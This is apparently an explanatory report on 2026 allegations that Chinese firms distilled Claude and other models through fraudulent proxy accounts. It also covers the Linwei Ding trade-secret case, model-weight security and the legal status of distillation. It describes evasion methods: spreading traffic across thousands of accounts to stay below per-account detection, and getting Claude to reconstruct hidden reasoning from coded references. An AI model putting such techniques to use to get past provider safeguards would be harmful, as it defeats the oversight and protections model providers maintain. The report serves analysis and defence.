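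The strongest evidence is the evidence that leads to individual people, if Anthropic read its data correctly. Timing is weaker evidence, since many heavy users switch to a new model the day it comes out. Anthropic said it was publishing the account to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence and one example prompt, which it had reworded.

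Account records also don't always show who sent a request. Chinese customers usually reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access and pass requests on under other names. Anthropic found one service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with the requests of unrelated customers. An investigator who has identified the accounts in such a network still has to work out which requests came from which customer.

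In April, after a White House memo about the alleged copying, the State Department named all three companies in a cable to its diplomats. GMA News reported that none of them immediately responded. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "baseless".

### Alibaba and the use of many small accounts

On 10 June Anthropic accused Alibaba, a much larger company, in a letter to the senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That was nearly twice as many exchanges as the other three companies combined, according to Music Business Worldwide.

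The campaign lasted 45 days, so it averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, which would be hard to miss if they came from one place. For a single account the average is much smaller:

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges a day

Someone who uses Claude at work could easily send 26 prompts in a day, so a provider that looks at accounts one at a time would find most of them ordinary. According to Help Net Security, American security agencies recommend looking for signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts.

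The figure of 26 also weakens the accusation, because Anthropic would have seen roughly the same number if thousands of Alibaba's programmers had been using Claude for their daily work. That would have broken Anthropic's rules on China, but it would not have been distillation. Programmers also pay for the abilities that Anthropic said the operators were after, including software engineering and long tasks.

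Anthropic supplied better evidence three months later. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it said that Alibaba's system added the same prompt to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then saved the reasoning and converted it into fine-tuning data. A programmer who wanted working code would have no reason to do this. Anthropic said the data helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but did not explain how it had connected the data to those versions.

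The later report also shows that the traffic was uneven. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. That is far more than a person would type, but a coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a day because it makes a new one at almost every step.

The state-run Global Times asked Alibaba about the letter, but Alibaba had not responded. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. In the quoted remarks, he does not say whether Alibaba was behind the accounts.

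Anthropic had an interest in how Congress received the letter. The company asked for penalties on Chinese laboratories that distil American models, an end to the loopholes that give them access to advanced chips, and help sharing information with other American companies. According to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, Anthropic also alleged that the Chinese government was complicit. American agencies later made a weaker claim about the government's role.

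### Claude's answers under other names

The September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five, which the table shows beside the earlier figures. The daily averages are totals divided by the number of days in each period. Where a period is given only in months, the average is calculated as if the campaign ran throughout those months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
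|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February | over 150,000 | not known |
| Moonshot | before 23 February | over 3.4 million | not known |
| MiniMax | before 23 February | over 13 million | not known |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
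| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The campaigns in the first three rows may have begun before 2026. The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice, but at least 122 million exchanges in the second figure are not in the first. Either the campaign grew quickly after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

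Some of these exchanges began with requests from the Chinese companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, so Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn it back into the reasoning.

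Anthropic says DeepSeek used the same trick and also relayed requests to Claude from selected customers who were using DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, gave customers its own model's answers but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began just as a free trial of one of its MiMo models was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi planned the trial partly to collect material, but a free trial is also a normal way to launch a product.

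If this account is accurate, the companies exposed sensitive customer data to an American firm. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer's requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. The customers presumably had not agreed to this. These claims are easier to test than a count of exchanges. Customers who kept the answers they received could compare them with Claude's, and Chinese regulators could demand the companies' records.

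Anthropic's evidence on the other two companies is less direct. It says that SenseTime trained on conversations bought from data vendors, who had got them from services that passed users' requests to Claude and kept copies. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax did this to collect exchanges for training. That is a reasonable guess, but reselling American models to Chinese customers could also be profitable on its own.

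### What the American agencies added

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory (AA26-251A) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which the agencies call by its international name, Z.AI. The agencies said distillation was the core of how these companies develop AI, rather than a supplement.

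SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies listed the American models they accuse each company of using and what each company wanted from them. According to the agencies, StepFun used several versions of Claude and GPT-5 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model, and accessed them through pools of employee accounts. They also say that Zhipu drew billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, and that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models that Moonshot allegedly used.

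Some of this probably repeats what the companies had already said. Anthropic's February account described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies also cited industry disclosures about proxy networks. Where the two accounts match, the advisory is weak confirmation, because both may be based on the same logs. The claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok add more, since Anthropic could not have seen that traffic on its own systems.

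The agencies said that Moonshot used Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to train Kimi K3, and the White House had made the same accusation in July. Anthropic has not publicly supported this claim. It said in September that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the only company it described as targeting Fable was Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to other models. Anthropic also said that the vast majority of the requests in Moonshot's ten-day relay went to Opus, an older family of models. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, or the remaining Moonshot requests may be the one case that involved Fable.

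The dates are also a problem. According to SecureWorld, the agencies said that DeepSeek used distillation in training R1 and V3, and listed Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models it distilled. All four came out after the original V3 and R1. GPT-5, for instance, was released in August 2025, about eight months after V3. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released under the same names during 2025. But of the models they listed, only some versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, which caused the shock of January 2025.

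The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure was never meant to cover every cost. DeepSeek multiplied the hours of chip use by a rental price, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains, and left out what it had spent on buying chips. Capacity's *Behind the DeepSeek hype* lists data gathering, salaries and failed attempts among the other costs to consider. So the figure would understate the cost of developing V3 even if DeepSeek had never used an American model.

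By "true cost", the agencies could also mean either what DeepSeek paid for the data or what it would have spent to create equally good data itself. If DeepSeek had bought all of R1's estimated 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data from an American company at, say, $10 per million tokens, it would have paid $64,000, or about 1% of $5.6 million. Creating the data itself could have cost far more, but that figure would be an estimate of what DeepSeek saved rather than what it paid.

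The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented this awareness as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The companies' silence isn't an admission, particularly when American officials are threatening sanctions and anything a company says could be used against it.

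### What Chinese researchers published

For its November 2026 report, Reuters reviewed Chinese documents including papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These do not depend on American companies' logs. The Straits Times published the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which describes three of the papers in some detail.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

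In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, to teach a smaller model to organise such work. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

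These papers are the firmest evidence that Chinese researchers have trained models on American ones, because the researchers themselves published which teacher model they used and which student model they trained. The Alibaba paper is particularly useful because it links a company that Anthropic accuses to the same practice a year earlier.

The papers are much weaker evidence of the covert campaigns. The Shanghai project's 10,750 examples are few compared with the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The researchers published their methods openly, and the teachers in all three papers were OpenAI models, not Claude. The papers also don't prove by themselves that anyone used false accounts. OpenAI had blocked access from China before it released o1, so the Shanghai researchers must have got o1's answers some other way, but they could have got them from a collaborator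 abroad or from a collection that someone else had made.

Reuters also found signs that distillation had become routine in the industry. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare material for training smaller models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies with too few chips because they can pay once for an American model to answer a hard question, then train a local system on that answer many times. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry how it distinguishes ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers. The ministry did not comment. If the report is right, at least some developers are unsure whether even their own government considers what they do acceptable.

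### From exchanges to a trained model

A large number of exchanges with Claude doesn't prove that a company trained on them. Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of their exchanges to answer customers, and those could become training data only if the companies saved them. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its internal research systems. Anthropic presents its totals as the scale of "distillation attacks", but they seem to include some of these other uses.

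The totals can also be too low. When SenseTime bought other people's conversations, it got training data without sending Claude any requests, and Anthropic's logs would show only the original users. A company that trained entirely on purchased conversations might not appear in the logs at all.

The largest totals would certainly be enough for training. Just 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be more than the 800,000 samples in DeepSeek's experiment. The two are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek's samples included R1's full reasoning, while an exchange can be anything from a word to a long program. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

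The best evidence of training comes from requests that were themselves a step in the process, because Anthropic could tell their purpose from their content rather than infer it from their number. According to Anthropic, Zhipu captured Claude's reasoning and sent it back to Claude to be cleaned for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these exchanges in ten days in June and found 273 accounts behind the operation. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation, then start and monitor the training runs.

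Even this evidence does not show how much the final models improved, since training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. Anthropic came closest to following the whole process with MiniMax, whose campaign it watched from the collection of answers to the release of the model, but it could not compare that model with one MiniMax had built without those answers.

### How far the accusations support each other

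Just Security, a publication on law and security policy, wrote that after the disclosures of February 2026 it was "clear" that engineering alone did not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. The case is stronger for some companies than for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and the three agencies have accused DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Anthropic each say they traced activity on their own systems to DeepSeek employees. Both Anthropic and the agencies named Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. Only the agencies named StepFun, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report.

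These accusers are not fully independent. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Music Business Worldwide reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Sharing can correct mistakes, since a second company may see that an account belongs to someone else, but it can also spread them. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an analyst who relied on the accounts alone could easily have blamed the wrong company.

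At least some of these attributions are probably right, because there are many of them and some closely match what Alibaba's researchers had already published. The exact totals are less certain because they depend on how each company sorted mixed traffic. An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could check both the attributions and the totals. The auditor would also need Alibaba's or Moonshot's training data to find out what went into Qwen or Kimi.

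## What has been stolen from inside American AI companies?

Few thefts from inside American AI companies have become public. In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres in 2022 and 2023 while building a career at Chinese start-ups. A jury convicted him in January 2026, but a judge later overturned the half of the verdict that involved the Chinese government. Nobody has publicly established that China has stolen the weights of an American frontier model, which would be far more valuable than the documents Ding took.

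### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google logged file transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

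Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three covered TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself, and the machines and software built around them. Two covered the machines and software Google built around GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together the secrets describe how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but they don't include any model's weights.

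Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Only 105 of them were at issue in the trial as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

In December 2023 Google detected Ding uploading more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them because he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. On about 29 December Google learned that he had presented a company of his own to investors in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage showed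 a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

### The two Chinese companies

Less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to develop software to speed up AI on GPUs. The emails indicated that the company had offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

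By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded and was running a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not tell Google about either company. Zhisuan proposed to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips, the same kind of system Google uses to run its data centres. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted the company, and an affiliate of the programme invested in return for a 7% stake. Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

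At the trial, the prosecution said the documents would let a competitor skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years. It also said that Ding uploaded more files when investors asked for technical details. The defence replied that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. According to Bloomberg Government, the defence also disputed whether they were secrets, since more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and patents had already disclosed some of the contents.

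The jury rejected the second argument. It didn't have to settle the first, because copying a trade secret can be a crime even if nobody ever uses it. No reported evidence shows that a Chinese company built anything from Google's designs, and by the time of sentencing, Ding's lawyers said Zhisuan was defunct.

### The verdict and what happened to it

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven counts of theft and added seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

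The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

The evidence for that came from Ding's business plans. He circulated a presentation citing Chinese policies on AI and applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. According to the indictment, China sponsors such programmes to reward people who bring home knowledge from research abroad. His application said his product would help China's computing infrastructure match the international level. A Zhisuan memo described plans to sell to government agencies and universities, and prosecutors said Ding intended to help two state-controlled bodies with a supercomputer and custom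 chips.

The difficulty was that Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, by the prosecution's own account, but the evidence of his interest in government customers dated from September 2023 or later. Judge Vince Chhabria told prosecutors in June 2026 that they had never connected the copying to that interest. They answered that a jury could infer he had the plan from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they hadn't presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

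In August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood, as Chhabria had refused to overturn them in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

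On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The prosecution wanted 70 months in prison, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports it as $2,500.

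Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated. Prosecutors have a helpful precedent from 2024, when an appeals court elsewhere upheld a conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage over turbine designs. According to the Federal Reporter's summary, that defendant had also sought Chinese government funding and explained how his companies fitted national policy. But he had sent the stolen secrets to his business partner, whereas defence lawyers say Ding gave the files to nobody.

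### What the case shows about the Chinese state

We can learn very little from Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts about whether Beijing was involved in the theft, and a successful appeal by the prosecution wouldn't change that much. The counts were about what Ding knew and intended. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria ruled before the trial that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. So even a guilty verdict would not have proved that Beijing was involved.

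The evidence shows that the Chinese state rewards people for bringing technical knowledge home, and that Ding wanted such a reward. These rewards are an incentive to steal, though most applicants to talent programmes presumably have only their own skills to offer. Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to an official.

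On 19 October 2026 the State Department also imposed sanctions, without a trial, on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It used a 2022 intellectual property law that the government had first applied that February, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The department found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft. If Zhisuan is defunct, the sanctions mostly affect its investor.

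The State Department said that Ding meant to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施*. This was a more modest purpose than the one the FBI had described in January. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### Other cases

Two earlier prosecutions linked to China concern self-driving cars. Xiaolang Zhang, who had worked on Apple's car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets. He had told Apple he was going to work for XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. In 2023 prosecutors charged another former Apple engineer, Weibao Wang, who had taken a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. He had flown to China after agents searched his home. Both cases involve AI in a broad sense, but the secrets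 would be little use in building a language model.

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI, which Toner described to the Senate, isn't clearly a case of Chinese theft. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

American companies also accuse former employees of taking secrets to American rivals. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI itself the following month. In an older case with no Chinese buyer, Anthony Levandowski, who later became an Uber executive, took confidential files from Google's self-driving car project. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.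 That is about one and a half times as long as Ding's sentence. Silicon Valley employees have long taken secrets to new jobs, so a theft by someone with plans in China is not by itself a sign of a national campaign.

### Why weights would be worth more

Ding's files could have helped a company build a better data centre, but the company would still have needed to get the chips and train a model on them. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model, and can remove its safeguards with a little more training.

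The file is small for something so expensive. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the size is:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

At two bytes each it would be two terabytes. Either would fit on a portable drive that anyone can buy in a shop.

On a network, though, a terabyte is easy to notice. The weights are roughly 24,000 times larger than the plain text of Ding's 14,000 pages, which would take up 42 megabytes at about 3,000 characters a page. Copying the weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. If the company limited traffic leaving its secure systems to 1 megabit per second, copying them would take three months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind because they make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender.

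Stolen weights are also of limited use. The thief needs a lot of compute to serve a frontier model to many users, and the weights don't include instructions for making the next version. New models arrive every few months, so stolen weights would lose much of their commercial value fairly quickly. They could matter for longer under a slowdown agreement, because new models would arrive less often.

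The best-known loss of model weights had no reported connection to China. Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Llama was not a frontier model, but the leak shows that a company has little control over weights once outsiders have them.

### How well are the weights protected?

Specialists often describe a company's security using five levels that Nevo and colleagues proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that the company could probably stop.

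| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
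| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Attackers can use mostly familiar methods. They can steal an employee's login, exploit faulty software, tamper with a supplier's product, get physical access to machines, or recruit or threaten someone who already has access. RAND's advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. It thought security level 5 was not yet possible and would take years and help from governments to reach.

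If China made stealing a particular model a national priority, only level 5 would be enough. Companies have described much weaker protection. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers or sophisticated insiders. That is probably closest to level 3, with weaker protection against insiders than level 3 calls for. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research. These are the companies' aims, and an outside test could find that their security falls short. The statements are also more than a year old, and both companies may have improved since.

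Ding's case gives some reason for doubt. Google had cameras, badge checks, logs of file transfers and restricted network access for employees travelling to China. Ding still took files for almost a year using a note-taking application, and later uploaded more from China. Google may well protect its weights much better than its design documents, but this was a fairly simple insider theft, which level 3 is supposed to prevent.

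### Is this better evidence than the evidence of distillation?

For the facts of a particular case, it is much better. Prosecutors had to produce Ding's files, emails and travel records, his lawyers could challenge all of it, and a jury and a judge both found that he stole trade secrets. The accusations against Alibaba, Moonshot and the others rest mainly on logs that only the accusers have seen. It's also telling that the claim about the Chinese government was the part of the Ding case that failed, since the American agencies' claim that Beijing probably knew about the distillation has never faced a similar test. (Whether copying a model's answers could count as stealing a trade secret is a separate legal question.)

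The cases are weaker evidence about China's progress. Ding was one engineer whose start-up failed, whereas the distillation campaigns allegedly involved most of China's leading developers. Nobody has traced a leading Chinese model to secrets taken from inside an American company.

Courts see only the thieves who get caught and whom American police can reach, so the small number of cases doesn't show that theft is rare. Google found Ding's earlier uploads after learning that he had pitched his company at a public event. A hacker who copied the same files from an office in China would probably never face an American jury, even if Google noticed.

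## Is training on a rival's model theft?

Training on a rival's model is probably not theft under current American law. A company that trains its model on Claude's answers without permission breaks Anthropic's terms, but it takes nothing that copyright or patent law clearly protects, and trade secret law doesn't fit the case well. The Chinese companies' use of false accounts is a bigger legal problem for them than the training itself, because the federal law against computer fraud may cover it. These are predictions, since Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) said in May that there was still no clear legal precedent, and no court is known to have decided the question since.

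### What American law protects

The contract claim is the simplest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all concluded that the distillers had broken their terms of service, which Toner described to the Senate as a contractual violation. The winner of a contract case can usually recover its losses, but it has to prove them. The Chinese companies or their resellers presumably paid for most of the answers, so Anthropic would have to claim for the business it later lost to a better Qwen or Kimi, which is very hard to measure. It would also have to work out whom to sue, since the name on a fraudulent account may be a reseller's or made up. Anthropic announced no lawsuit when it made its first accusations in February, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

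Sokhansanj points out that an AI system cannot be an author under copyright law, so its answers have copyright only where a person contributed enough to them. That person would more likely be the customer who wrote the prompt than anyone at Anthropic. Copyright could cover the software behind Claude, but a distiller never sees it. Patents don't fit any better, because a student model can learn from text without using the teacher's patented methods, and the AI companies have not claimed otherwise.

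Trade secret law comes closest to a law against theft, and prosecutors used it to convict Linwei Ding. But Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone with an account, so it would struggle to show that an ordinary answer is a secret.

*Compulife Software v. Newman* shows how broadly a court might read trade secret law. Compulife had a database of life insurance quotes, which people could look up online. A competitor allegedly collected enough of the database this way to threaten Compulife's business, and a federal appeals court let the trade secret claim go ahead. By analogy, a hundred million of Claude's answers might give away a trade secret even though one answer doesn't. Sokhansanj considers this the furthest the argument could go and thinks it still doesn't cover distillation, because Compulife had a particular database to protect and also accused its competitor of copying code. Claude's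 answers don't exist until someone asks for them, so a distiller who collects them is not rebuilding a file that Anthropic was keeping secret. Toner suggested that distillation could still perhaps count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data.

The trade secret claim is stronger for Claude's hidden reasoning, which is much more like a secret. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning traces, and Anthropic has since said that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's reasoning. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal statute for civil cases, also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. But the Act permits reverse engineering, and a Chinese company's lawyers would say their client only asked a product questions and studied the answers. A recent lawsuit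 over jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) included a trade secret claim, but the parties settled before the court ruled on it.

### False accounts and the computer fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely ruled out applying it to people who are allowed to use a system but use it in a forbidden way. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His department's rules forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database, and the Court held that his improper purpose did not violate the Act. By the same logic, an ordinary customer who breaks Anthropic's rules by training a model on Claude's answers generally does not violate the Act.

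A company that evades a ban is in a worse legal position. AI companies often cut off accounts they suspect of distillation, and someone who returns under a false name is bypassing a block on access, not just breaking a rule about use. Sokhansanj therefore considers the CFAA more promising than trade secret law. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* also suggests that the CFAA may be a more direct fit.

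Computer fraud is probably the strongest theory for the campaigns that Anthropic described, especially where new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, but it has gaps. The defendants in *Cuomo* used real people's credentials to reach protected records, while distillers mostly got answers that any paying customer could have had. If a Chinese company hired a proxy service, the service may have created the false accounts, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew about them. A company that bought other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, didn't need to access Anthropic's computers to get them. Even a strong criminal case might go no further than an indictment if the defendants stayed in China.

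### Why some people call it theft anyway

People who call distillation theft often have in mind who paid for the original model. Just Security points out that American companies invest billions in computing power and try to earn it back by selling access to their models. That becomes much harder if a competitor can use those models' answers to build a cheaper one and then give away the weights.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (quoted in Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). According to MeriTalk, he said in a post the same day that the campaigns were meant "to steal American AI". Anthropic's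 wording was slightly more careful in February, when it accused the three companies of acting "to illicitly extract Claude's capabilities".

Some witnesses before Congress have also used the language of theft. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, describes a coordinated campaign to steal and subvert American technology, but lists distillation separately from "directly stealing" it. According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended new laws in May 2025 to criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service, which suggests that existing law did not already make it a crime.

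Sokhansanj objects that distillers never take the model itself, and that if breaking the terms of service were enough to make something theft, almost any misuse of a website could be theft. Sokhansanj also worries that the remedy, a new property right in a model's answers, would let a few large companies keep learning from everyone else's work while stopping others from learning from theirs.

Distillation without permission is also common in the United States. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". His testimony is good evidence because it was an admission about his own company, which competes directly with OpenAI. Fudan University also cites two American academic models, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, which were trained on data connected with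 GPT models. These are weaker parallels, since people largely accept distillation for research that doesn't produce a commercial rival.

Fudan University's other example doesn't really fit. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first didn't mention this. But K2.5 was an open-weight model, so the company didn't need to extract anything.

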